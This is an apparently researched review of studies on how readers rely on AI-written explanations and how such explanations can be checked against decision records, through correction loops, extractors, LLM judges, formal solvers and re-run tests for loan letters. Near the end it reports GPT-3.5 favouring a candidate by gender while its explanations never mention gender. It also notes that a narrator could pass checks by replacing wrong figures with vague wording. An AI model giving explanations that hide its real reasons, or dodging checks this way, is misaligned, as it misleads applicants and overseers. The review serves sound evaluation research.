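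The radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points ahead of those without help and 7.2 points ahead of those who saw little explanation. The researchers say this is because the doctors could better judge the advice. But the reasoning did not lead them to reject more wrong diagnoses than an answer with little explanation did. Part of the gain probably came from GPT-4 being right more often. It was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it gave little or no explanation. When it listed several diagnoses, the first was right in 65 percent.

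The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for these differences, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. That comparison excludes many of the cases where the format could have mattered most, so it doesn't settle the question. The step-by-step texts were about three times as long as the near-bare ones. After the researchers adjusted for decision time and the length of the texts and answers, the gain over working without help fell to 4.6 points.

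Reasoning seems to help most when readers can check it for themselves, as with law school admission questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations for these questions raised the rate at which people agreed with the AI's right answers from 62.5 to 89.2 percent. The rate at which they corrected its wrong answers rose from 27.5 to 47.5 percent, which still left more than half uncorrected.

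### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to outside sources let readers check an answer against something the language model did not write. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested such links with 308 people who answered difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers from the model, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without three working links. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with the model's.

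| What came with the answer | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Sources alone improved both figures, but adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers almost back to its original level. With sources, people also spent about 11 seconds longer on a question when the answer was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong, perhaps because they were trying to resolve a conflict.

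Most participants (189 of 308) did not click on any source. When the model was wrong, people who had clicked got the answer right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but did not click. Careful people may be more likely to click, so this difference does not measure the effect of clicking.

Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts about half the continent's people in Brazil. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it did not. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people less likely to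 accept right answers. It does suggest a risk in having a language model polish a text, since the model might remove a contradiction that would have alerted the reader.

Readers who examine the sources can still make mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. They had to rate whether each passage supported the model's answer before keeping or changing their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

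The effect of the advice depended heavily on those ratings. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer in 93 of the 121 cases where at least one passage seemed to support it, and in 17 of the 50 where none did. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a passage seemed to support the model's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where none did. A passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support a conclusion that it does not establish.

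These last figures rest on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which passages looked supportive. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so some may have rated them generously because they already found the answer convincing. The study also had no group that saw the answer without passages. Still, the result casts doubt on whether showing evidence is enough to protect readers, because these physicians had to consider every passage and many abandoned correct answers anyway.

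### Links from the text to the record

When a separate system makes the decision, its record of that decision is the obvious source for the explanation to link to. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) describes SymGen, a method that could create these links. The language model writes references to fields in a table instead of copying their contents. A program then fills in the values and lets the reader see where each one came from. In a loan letter, "48 months" would link to the loan length in the record.

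Unlike most of the other changes, these links save readers time. In a test, people took an average of 1.98 minutes to check a text with the links and 2.50 minutes without them, a saving of about a fifth. They also found the work easier with the links and felt slightly more confident.

In a loan letter, the link should show both the loan length, 48 months, and whether that length raised or lowered the estimated risk. Narrators rarely miscopy numbers but more often reverse a factor's direction, so a link that only confirmed the number would miss the more common mistake.

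Readers still have to judge what they find. *Traceable Text* (2024), which links phrases in a summary to passages in its source, reports that some readers started from the summary and others from the source. Its test covered only one kind of text and a narrow kind of question. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026), 18 people checked summaries of 60 documents, always with links from individual claims to the evidence. Arranging the documents by their relation to the summary raised the average score from 6.3 to 8.6 out of 10. Nearly all the improvement came from tasks such as finding topics and relevant documents. The arrangement did not significantly help people identify claims that the documents contradicted or did not support.

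### Making readers commit or wait

*Cognitive forcing* interrupts the habit of accepting advice, for example by making people give their own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and pauses for the same purpose. In dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, physicians who read GPT-4V's text deferred more when they saw the advice first, which gave a reason to try cognitive forcing with explanations.

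In the best-known test, from 2021, researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI system suggested a replacement and explained it with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. It picked the right ingredient three times in four. Some people saw this advice immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

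When the system picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw the advice immediately followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those under cognitive forcing. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent, still below the 49 percent among people with no AI help.

Overall accuracy in finding the ingredient was almost the same, at 56 percent without forcing and 57 percent with it. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 percent when the suggestion was right. People also found the systems with forcing more complex. The benefit was clearest among people who enjoy thinking hard, so an organisation could not count on it for all its staff.

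Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people used AI recommendations to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias. In another study it cites, showing people only part of an AI system's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better. *Explaining Too Much?* (2026) suggests asking people for their own reasoning before showing them a model's, which would take longer than asking only for an answer.

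### Warnings outside the text

A warning can appear beside an explanation without changing the explanation's wording. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a fixed warning with two other changes in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered each question on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

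The warning told readers to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. A second version highlighted words that the language model had assigned a low probability. A third gave the argument but left readers to work out the answer it supported. The table covers the law questions and counts only cases where the advice differed from the reader's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
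|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a fixed warning | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

The fixed warning was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed. The other two changes reduced reliance on wrong advice more, but people also seemed to follow less of the right advice. With the jars, none of the changes significantly improved the ratio. Leaving out the final sum made people much less likely to move towards good estimates (67 percent, down from 91). It also nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice, relative to the time they had taken to answer alone.

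The warning is attractive because it added little reading time, but the evidence for it is one result on two questions. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a message that never changes. A clerk who sees the same sentence under every loan letter will probably ignore it within days. A warning that appears only when a check has found a problem would give her a reason to look. *Quality Without Usefulness* proposes something similar, a separate warning for unusual inputs.

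Designers can also mark individual statements. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes a writing tool called InkSync, which highlights text that appears to introduce new information and prompts the user to verify it. A loan system could similarly highlight any reason that does not come from the record. This would be more useful than highlighting improbable words, because the narrator's probabilities apply to its own wording and do not measure the decider's uncertainty about the applicant.

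### Which results should carry over to a separate decider

Most of these experiments used a language model that explained its own answer. The evidence for cognitive forcing should carry over best to explanations of another system's decisions, because forcing changes what readers do before they see any explanation, and the meal experiment simulated a separate system with numerical explanations. Forcing may not be enough for loan decisions, though. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, participants all decided alone first but still ended up agreeing with most of the model's wrong predictions. Some had made the same mistake on their own, and no group saw the prediction first, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first helped.

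Fixed warnings should also work in much the same way whatever system made the decision, though it is just as uncertain how long their effect lasts. Showing step-by-step reasoning will work only if the system records the steps it actually took. A rule engine does, so a clerk can check each step against the file. A random forest's SHAP values contain no chain of reasoning, so a language model asked for one would have to invent it.

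Two-sided explanations need a new test. SHAP values show which features raised the estimated risk and which lowered it, but the estimate already includes both. If a good credit history lowered an applicant's estimated risk by five points, a clerk who treated it as a further reason to doubt the refusal would count it twice. A real argument against the decision would use something the model did not know, such as a new job. Two-sided letters would also depend on narrators describing favourable facts correctly, and the small models tested by Van den Bulck and colleagues failed to do so more than half the time.

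Links to the decision record also need testing, because the record comes from the decider and will usually agree with the decision even when the decision is wrong. The sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues helped because they were independent of the model and could contradict it. Links to the record can help a clerk catch the narrator's mistakes, but they might also make a wrong refusal look well supported, as the passages apparently did for some of the physicians. To catch the decider's mistakes, the clerk would need links to independent evidence, such as the applicant's payslips.

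Chanda and colleagues propose experiments that separately vary whether the advice is correct and how good the evidence is. For loan letters, researchers could vary whether the decision is right and whether the letter matches the record. Readers would probably find a wrong decision hardest to catch when the letter matches the record, because every link they followed would confirm the letter's account.

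## Checking the text against the decision record

A clerk with links to the decision record can catch some of a narrator's mistakes, but only if she follows the links. A program can compare every letter with the record before anyone reads it. The record is a table and the letter is prose, so the program first has to turn the letter back into a table.

### From sentences to claims

The usual procedure has six steps:

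1. An extractor, normally another language model, lists each factor in the letter with its stated value, direction and rank.
2. Ordinary code finds the same factor in the decision record.
3. The code compares the two entries by fixed rules and notes any difference.
4. The narrator receives the list of errors and rewrites the letter.
5. The extractor and the code check the new version.
6. If errors remain after a set number of rounds, the system withholds the letter or sends one based on a fixed template.

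Suppose a German loan letter includes the sentence "Your critical credit history counted against you." The extractor would list the factor as credit history, its value as "critical" and its direction as raising the risk. In the record, the same factor lowered the risk, so the code would report a sign error. The extractor should not have access to the record, because it might then list what the letter should contain instead of what it does.

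The code has to check the text against the record of the individual case, not against general rules such as "a high income lowers the risk". Pratama and Tseng examined how income affected their credit model's output for 100 applicants. The effect went in the more common direction for only 53 of them, so code that relied on a general rule about income would have been wrong nearly half the time.

Pratama and Tseng recommend three checks. Every factor in the text must be among those in the prompt, every direction must match, and the text must mention the factor with the largest contribution. The explanation that cited an applicant's age, income and venture plans as problems, but not the size of the loan, would have failed all three, and a template would have replaced it. Code can do the comparison, but it can't reliably tell whether a sentence of free prose presents a factor as good or bad,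 so the checks may need further model calls, although Pratama and Tseng say they don't.

### A test of the correction loop

He and Martens tested such a loop in March 2026. They took 20 cases from each of five datasets covering student exams, football awards, German credit, diabetes and strokes. A DeepSeek model wrote narratives about the four most important features in each case. It produced four sets of 100, and the researchers kept the worst set to leave room for improvement. Five language models then checked and revised these texts, with the same model doing both jobs in each run.

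In the simplest version, the narrator received only the locations of the errors, such as an error in the value of the feature "savings". Claude Sonnet 4.5 found errors in 30 of the 100 narratives before revision, in 6 after one revision and in 3 after two. Other versions also gave the narrator corrections, such as moving a sentence or changing a positive influence to a negative one. Code generated these corrections, and in some versions a language model condensed them. He and Martens also tried adding a *coherence agent*, a language model that suggested ways to make the text flow better.

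The table shows how many of the 100 narratives still had errors after two revisions, according to the extractor.

| Model | Errors named only | Corrections from code | Corrections condensed by a language model | Corrections from code, plus coherence agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 5 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 8 | 41 |
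| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 13 | 35 |

Claude did worse when it received more specific instructions, but the difference is smaller than it looks. When He and Martens read the narratives that still had reported errors, they found that some of the errors were false alarms by the extractor. Discounting these, they consider the three versions without a coherence agent about equally good for Claude.

Specific instructions sometimes prevented a correction. One narrative about a student discussed the four factors in the right order, but the sentence about the least important one began with "most critically", so the extractor reasonably ranked that factor second. The resulting instruction was to reorder the sentences and change nothing else. The sentences were already in order, so Claude left the misleading phrase in place.

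Three of the other models needed the extra help. DeepSeek failed to fix 14 narratives in the simplest version, and He and Martens attribute ten of those failures to unclear feedback. They suggest that Claude and GPT-5 could work out the right correction from the SHAP table in their prompt. An organisation with a weaker narrator would probably do better to spell out each correction.

The coherence agent undid much of the progress. For instance, it suggested grouping the favourable factors together, which reads well but loses the order of importance. It also sometimes suggested reversing a factor's direction to fit common sense. With Claude and corrections from code, rank accuracy fell on four of the five datasets. Part of the damage came from the design of these versions, which kept revising narratives that were already correct. A system that polished the text first and checked it last could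 at least detect such changes.

### When the extractor misreads the letter

In a study by He and Martens, the five models still reported errors in 27 of their 500 final narratives after up to nine revisions with corrections from code. The researchers traced 23 of the 27 to mistakes by the extractor.

Ambiguous wording about importance caused many of these mistakes. In one football narrative, ball possession "slightly" improved a team's chances of an award, and attempts on goal gave a "minor" boost. The text didn't show which mattered more, so extractors disagreed. In the simplest version of the loop, Claude changed the wording to "the second most impactful factor" and "the third most important feature". The extractor could then rank the two factors correctly, and a human reader probably could too.

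He and Martens also tried a majority vote. All five models independently extracted the claims from each narrative. Code discarded any list whose features differed from the most common set, then chose the most frequent answer for each rank, direction and value, or the first answer if there was a tie. With voting, the simplest loop left one faulty narrative instead of three for Claude, and 15 instead of 23 for Llama.

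Voting made DeepSeek's results worse in four of the five versions because DeepSeek was the best extractor and the other models outvoted it. He and Martens examined 18 narratives that the vote had misread. DeepSeek had read 13 of them correctly, and every model had misread another four. Voting works best when most voters are right and their mistakes are unrelated, but an ambiguous sentence can mislead several models at once.

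Longer explanations are also harder to check. When the narratives covered eight features instead of four, Claude's final rank accuracy fell from 96 to 94 percent and Mistral's fell from 98 to 81 percent.

### False alarms and missed errors

A false alarm leads to an unnecessary rewrite or a plain template, while a missed error sends a false explanation to an applicant. Researchers know more about false alarms because they can read the few texts that the extractor flags, whereas misses are scattered among the many that pass. He and Martens left misses out of their analysis, so the 97 Claude narratives counted as faithful are those in which Claude itself found no error.

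They justified this with an earlier test by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, who shuffled the SHAP values among the features before GPT-4o wrote 60 narratives. With GPT-4o then acting as the extractor, the check flagged all 60. The researchers also wrote 60 narratives themselves and judged 53 correct. The extractor raised a false alarm on one of those 53.

The extractor caught all 60 shuffled narratives, but shuffling usually creates several errors in a text, and the extractor had to find only one for the text to count as caught. It might still miss a single reversed direction in an otherwise accurate letter. Even for such obvious errors, the result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5 percent.

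Van den Bulck and colleagues checked their extractor on 100 randomly chosen letters. They used a Grok model from xAI, which had supplied none of the narrators, because language models tend to favour text from their own family. The extractor made no mistakes on 94 letters. The errors in the other six were three wrong values, one wrong direction, one wrong choice of the top three factors and one missed probability. They also checked the extractions behind every significant difference between social groups.

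Whether the extractor is accurate enough depends on how often the narrator makes mistakes. Suppose a bank writes 1,000 letters and 40 of them reverse a factor, which is roughly the estimated rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the extractor catches all 40 and wrongly flags one in 53 of the others, it will raise about 18 false alarms, so nearly a third of the flagged letters will be correct. If the narrator instead gets 300 letters wrong, only about 4 percent of the flagged letters will be correct. The one-in-53 rate is based on a single false alarm, but at any fixed rate, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged letters as narrators improve.

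The instructions to the extractor can also cause mistakes. Van den Bulck and colleagues required a direction for each of the three main factors, with no option for "not stated". They also specified in the prompt that the text was about a negative outcome. If a letter mentioned a missing checking account without explaining how it counted, the extractor would have to guess, and might assume it counted against the applicant. This is the same common-sense assumption that misleads narrators. An "unclear" option would let the system request a clearer sentence from the narrator instead.

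Using the same model as narrator and extractor increases this risk, because the extractor may read an ambiguous sentence as the narrator intended, while an applicant would read it differently. He and Martens used one model for both jobs in their main runs. Their voting experiment used a mix of extractors, but they did not design it to measure shared blind spots.

### Scores that reward vagueness

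A narrator can write "your loan is rather long" instead of giving the number of months. The extractor then has no value to compare, and researchers must decide how to score the missing value. He and Martens count it as correct. Van den Bulck and colleagues exclude it from the score, as Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues did before them.

Suppose a letter discusses four features and states the values of two, one of them correctly. The table also includes a stricter rule for comparison.

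| Treatment of unstated values | Score for this letter | Score for a letter with no values |
|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | (1 + 2) / 4 = 75% | 100% |
| Leave out | 1 / 2 = 50% | No score |
| Count as wrong | 1 / 4 = 25% | 0% |

Researchers have good reason to avoid the strictest rule, since a letter full of figures is tiresome to read. But under either of the published rules, the narrator could raise this letter's score to 100 percent by deleting the wrong figure. In a correction loop, a narrator told that its savings figure is wrong could write "modest savings" and pass the next check. This can't have had much effect on He and Martens's results, because their narratives had a value accuracy of 99 percent before any revision. It would matter more with a less accurate narrator. Reporting both how many values a letter states and how many are right would expose the problem.

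A high average accuracy can also hide how many letters contain errors. Before Claude's first revision, rank accuracy was 90.5 percent, sign accuracy 95.8 percent and value accuracy 99 percent, for an average of about 95 percent. Yet 30 of the 100 narratives contained at least one error, because each made up to 12 claims that the code could check. A bank that wants to know how many applicants it has misinformed needs to count the letters that contain errors.

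### Language models as judges

Some systems skip the extraction and ask a second language model whether the text matches the record. Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, using three fairly small models that organisations can run on their own computers. One model wrote explanations from the output of methods such as SHAP and LIME. A different model judged whether the explanations were faithful, coherent, complete and free of invented details, then accepted or rejected them. The researchers also labelled the explanations by hand.

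OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b wrote 940 explanations, of which 209 were wrong. The best judge, Qwen3 30B, accepted 27 of the wrong ones and rejected 18 of the 731 right ones. Keeping only the explanations it accepted cut the share of wrong ones from 22 percent to just under 4 percent. DeepSeek-R1 14B accepted 200 of the 209 wrong explanations. Its overall accuracy was 76 percent, slightly below the 78 percent that a judge would have scored by accepting everything.

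Qwen3 also made no mistakes in a separate test with planted errors, such as swapped features or reversed directions. It did worse on errors that arose naturally, which is another reason for caution about the test with shuffled SHAP values.

When the judge rejected an explanation, the narrator used its reasons to try again. Mermigkis and colleagues tested this on 65 faulty explanations with four pairs of models, and within ten revisions the judges had accepted 63 or 64 of them. Acceptance does not prove that the final texts were right, and repeated attempts give a wrong text more chances to pass. Suppose a judge misses 13 percent of wrong texts, as Qwen3 did, and its misses are independent. If every draft is wrong, the chance that it accepts one is about 34 percent within three drafts and 75 percent within ten. The loop stops at the first accepted draft, so it partly selects for errors that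 the judge misses. A check by a different model, or by a person who reads a sample of accepted letters, would help reveal these errors.

Mermigkis and colleagues do not report separately how well the judges compared numbers. Organisations have little reason to use a language model for this, because code can compare 48 with 60 exactly. Language models can also judge specific claims poorly, as the automatic grader did in the chess study by Kim and colleagues. The judging loop is also slow, and each explanation takes an estimated five to seven model calls and about three minutes.

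Code can check many kinds of statement if a system's designers prepare for them. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that explains in prose what happens inside a language model. The tool compares its explanations with the underlying data using fixed checks, which confirmed 508 of 542 items. The rate ranged from 87 to 100 percent depending on the kind of explanation.

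### Templates and formal checks

Templates avoid extraction because code writes the claims directly. A template sentence might read "The length of your loan, [value], [raised or lowered] our estimate of your risk." The code copies the loan's length from the record and chooses the verb from the sign of the SHAP value. Unless the code has a bug, the sentence will match the record. Pratama and Tseng recommend a template as the fallback for their credit system but did not measure its accuracy.

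If a letter combines template sentences with free text, the narrator must leave the template sentences intact. A simple text search can confirm that it has.

A *formal entailment check* is more ambitious. It translates a set of rules and a claim into logic, and a program called a solver works out how they are related. If K stands for the rules and the facts of the case, and c for the claim, there are three possible results when K is consistent:

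- K ⊨ c: the claim follows from the rules and facts.
- K ⊨ ¬c: the claim contradicts them.
- Neither holds: the rules and facts do not settle the claim.

Checking the text with a solver that has all the rules and the applicant's full file can catch errors that a comparison with the trace would miss. For example, the lender has one rule on debt and another on missed payments. An applicant who fails both receives a letter promising approval once the debt is down to 45 percent of income. The trace contains only the debt rule, so nothing in it contradicts the promise, but the solver can prove that the promise is false. A random forest's SHAP values do not give a solver rules to use.

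Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a version of this method, called Automated Reasoning checks, for text from language models. *VERAFI* (2025), which describes a system for financial questions, explains how such tools use a language model to turn a plain-language policy into formal rules, each with a plain-language equivalent. The VERAFI system puts these rules in the prompt as guidance but does not check the finished answer against them. That may improve the answer, but Pratama and Tseng's case shows that a narrator can contradict information in its prompt.

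AWS's published accuracy figure for its product is "up to 99%" (*Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*, 2025; *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*, 2026). This is the seller's own figure and a maximum, so a bank cannot use it to estimate how many faulty loan letters the product would catch. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the product returns its findings but does not block anything, so the customer's software must decide whether to send the text, rewrite it or ask the user for clarification.

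*Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness in constraint reasoning, argues for a formal checker as the final safeguard because a language model acting as judge can show only that an answer is probably correct. It argues that even strong judges accept too many wrong answers to keep violations below 1 percent. But a formal checker's guarantee covers only the logical formula. A language model usually translates the letter into that formula, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the translation.

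Translation is the least reliable step. According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), software can readily check whether a formula is well formed, but checking whether it preserves the meaning of the original sentence is still an open problem. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites work on a particularly awkward case, in which the translation is wrong but the solver's verdict stays the same.

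For example, a letter might include the sentence "Your debt of 52 percent is above our limit of 50 percent" when the real limit is 45 percent. If the translation keeps only the claim that the debt was too high, the solver will correctly confirm it. The applicant may then reduce the debt to 50 percent, which is still too much. One proposed safeguard translates the formula back into words and checks that the meaning has survived. It would catch the omission only if it compared those words with the original letter, because the formula would lack the limit too.

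### What a perfect score leaves out

The German loan letter by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100 percent for values, directions and ranks, and gave the correct probability. It also made claims that the record did not support, such as that a low account balance "signals limited financial cushion" and had raised concerns about repayment. The random forest had only found a statistical pattern in old loans, and the SHAP values do not explain why that pattern exists.

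The letter also advised the applicant to ask for a much shorter loan, ideally about 18 months, and perhaps a smaller one. The prompt had asked for advice on what to do next, but nothing in the record showed that an 18-month loan would be approved. Claude had no SHAP value for the size of the loan, so it could not know whether a smaller one would help. Testing this advice would require rerunning the decider on the changed application.

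Extractors can at least find such added reasons. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had their extractor list the reason the text suggested for each factor, and He and Martens kept this instruction in their prompt. Neither study had a record of true reasons to compare the lists with. A bank could keep a list of reasons its staff had approved and remove any others from its letters.

To find omissions, the code has to start from the record and look for each factor in the letter, because a check that starts from the letter's claims cannot find what the letter leaves out. Van den Bulck and colleagues did this for the three main factors. *NEURON* also weighted the factors by their SHAP values, so that omitting a major factor counted more than omitting a minor one. In the refusal that Pratama and Tseng audited, the narrator left out the size of the loan, which accounted for roughly half the combined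 weight of the factors in the audit. A simple count would have treated it like any other factor. Neither approach can find a factor that the designers removed when they shortened the record.

Emphasis is harder to check. A letter can correctly give the loan's length as the main reason and then spend most of its space on the applicant's credit history. The extractor would return the right ranks, but the applicant might remember the credit history.

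The comparison also doesn't measure tone. Ministral 14B's explanation to one applicant included "your checking account balance was negative, which is a red flag". An extractor would record the same value and direction for this as for a statement that the negative balance slightly raised the estimated risk, but the applicant would probably find the "red flag" wording much more alarming.

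## Checking the explanation against the decider itself

An explanation can match the decision record and still be wrong about the decision. For example, SHAP values may attribute half of a model's estimate to a basic bank account, even though the model never uses the account type. Running the model again with a different account type would show the mistake, because the estimate would stay the same.

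Such tests are easier to interpret when the decider is a separate program. A language model's first answer can affect how it treats a changed version of the question, so *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) calls for each new run to start in a fresh context. A random forest or a fixed set of rules carries nothing over from one case to the next.

### Replaying the trace

The simplest check is to run the decider again on the stored input. With a rule engine, the same rules should fire and give the same result. If they don't, the log or the stored input is wrong, or the software has changed.

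*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a paper on systems that learn by trial and error, warns against merging three checks into one score. A chain of digital fingerprints shows that nobody edited the log. Replay shows that the recorded steps can be reproduced under the same conditions. Tracing a decision back to its rule shows which part of the system produced it. None of these checks shows that the rules faithfully explain the neural network they came from.

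Replaying a decision also depends on which files the organisation saved and how it arranged them. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a language model acting as auditor searched the records of 44 runs in which AI agents developed trading strategies. When the files were arranged by stage and linked to each other, the auditor found all the evidence it was asked for, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. It found 43 percent of the evidence when the same files were in no particular order, and 28 percent when it had only the final files. No decision could be replayed in either of those cases.

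An explanation needs to match the decider's steps as well as its verdict. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that was run three times on a record with a negative trade price. It quarantined the record every time, but called a tool for alerting a person only in the first run. The explanation "We quarantined the record and alerted a colleague" would be true only of that run.

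A perfect replay confirms what the decider did, but the tester has to change the input to find out which facts the decision depended on.

### The re-run test

The *re-run test* turns a stated reason into a prediction about what the decider would do with a changed input. For a loan refusal, it could work like this:

1. Rewrite the reason as a prediction. "We refused your application because of the length of the loan" becomes "With a shorter loan and everything else the same, the decider would have approved the application."
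2. Choose the new values before running anything, preferably from the range seen among real applicants.
3. Choose some control changes to facts the letter does not mention. The prediction for these is that the refusal will stand.
4. Run the same version of the decider on each changed application.
5. Count a hit when the result matches the prediction and a miss when it doesn't, with separate totals for facts the letter names and facts it leaves out.

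Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 25 percent. The decider estimates the risk of one applicant, who wants a 48-month loan, at 40 percent, and the refusal letter gives the length of the loan as the only reason.

| Change to the application | Prediction | New estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan of 36 months | Approval | 31% | Miss |
| Loan of 24 months | Approval | 22% | Hit |
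| Loan of 12 months | Approval | 17% | Hit |
| Different purpose for the loan | Refusal | 40% | Hit |
| Five years in current job instead of one | Refusal | 23% | Miss |

The first miss occurred because the letter did not specify how much shorter the loan had to be. The last is more serious because the letter left out time in the current job, which could have reversed the decision by itself. Comparing the letter with the record would not have revealed this omission if the designers had cut that feature before passing the record to the narrator.

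The prediction has to match the explanation's wording. "The length of your loan raised our estimate" implies only that a shorter loan would lower the estimate, so with that wording the 36-month run would confirm the prediction.

Control changes matter because some decisions are so close to the threshold that almost any change reverses them. *HOLogicBench* uses the same precaution when testing whether language models respond to changed facts. It changes one fact at a time in 250 legal and financial cases while keeping the rules fixed, and accepts a case only if one possible change reverses the correct decision and another does not.

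"Because" can also mean that the stated facts were enough for a refusal, whatever else was in the file. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tests both meanings on a network traffic classifier, first by removing only the cited evidence and then by keeping only that evidence. A loan decider can't process an application with most fields blank, so a tester would keep the cited facts and replace the others with values from other applicants.

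Advice on how to change a decision needs its own test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, argues that identifying the facts behind an answer and finding a realistic change that would alter it are different abilities and should be scored separately. In the German letter, Claude's suggestion of an 18-month loan is a claim about such a change. Running the random forest once more with that loan term would have shown whether the advice was good.

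Using both kinds of check can also help locate a fault. If a letter matches its record but fails the re-run test, the error probably comes from the record, unless the test handles that kind of case badly.

### Where the test breaks

The refusal under two lending rules is one such case. A tester who changed one fact at a time would conclude that neither the debt nor the missed payments mattered. *HOLogicBench* avoids the problem by changing only facts that belong to every set of facts supporting the original decision. A benchmark can exclude the remaining cases, but a bank has to write to those applicants too. The bank could change facts in pairs. The 17 features of the German credit model form 136 pairs, which is manageable, but 131,072 combinations of any size.

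Interacting features can also let an incomplete explanation pass. Suppose a lender refuses loans over 36 months only if the applicant has no guarantor. A letter that gives the 48-month term as the reason will pass, because the lender would approve a shorter loan. But the lender would also have approved the 48-month loan with a guarantor, and the applicant might have found it easier to get one than to repay within 36 months. Only a control change to the guarantor field would show that the guarantor also matters.

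Some changed inputs describe cases that could not exist. An applicant can't be 22 years old with 20 years in the same job. A shorter loan for the same sum means higher monthly payments, so a tester who shortens the loan also has to raise the payment if the decider takes it as a separate input. The forecasting study *Quality Without Usefulness* did not adjust the other inputs when it created new ones by moving the week of the year by 13 weeks or changing past consumption by 25 percent, so a winter week moved to spring could keep its winter consumption figures.

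Using real cases avoids many of these mistakes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took their changed inputs from existing datasets, choosing people who differed from the original person in at most two features. But a bank may have no sufficiently similar cases on file for an unusual applicant.

When a decider involves chance, the tester has to run it repeatedly on the original and changed applications and compare refusal rates. If a system refuses the same application 70 percent of the time, one approval after a change is weak evidence that the change mattered. The tester also needs the version of the system that made the decision. A bank that retrains its model in March can't use the new version to test the explanation in a letter from February, so it has to keep the old one, along with its settings and thresholds.

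A decision is harder to rerun if it relied on an outside service, such as a credit agency whose data change every day. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that saves each response from a language model or other tool together with the request that produced it. In a replay, the software returns the saved response whenever the request is identical, which is enough to repeat the original decision. But if a tester changes the applicant's address and the system sends that address to the agency, no saved response matches the new request. Sending the request to the agency again would mix today's data with data from the original decision.

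A person's decision can't be rerun. A clerk who overruled the decider may remember the case, but her answer about a changed file would be a new judgment. For steps like these, *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) proposes keeping enough information to reconstruct how the process moved from one state to the next: the input, the exchanges with outside systems, the check applied to the result, and the outcome. An auditor can use this record to confirm who decided what, but not to test the clerk's stated reason.

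### Comparing what matters with what the text mentions

The re-run test is more informative when it covers every fact in the application, including those the letter doesn't mention. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind for language models that explain their own answers. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74 percent of the time, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

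The method uses a second language model to list the concepts in a question, such as age or wealth, and to write versions with each concept changed or removed. For each concept, Matton and colleagues then measure how far the tested model's answers shift when the concept changes and how often its explanations present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, so a model scores well if its explanations most often cite the concepts that affect its answers most.

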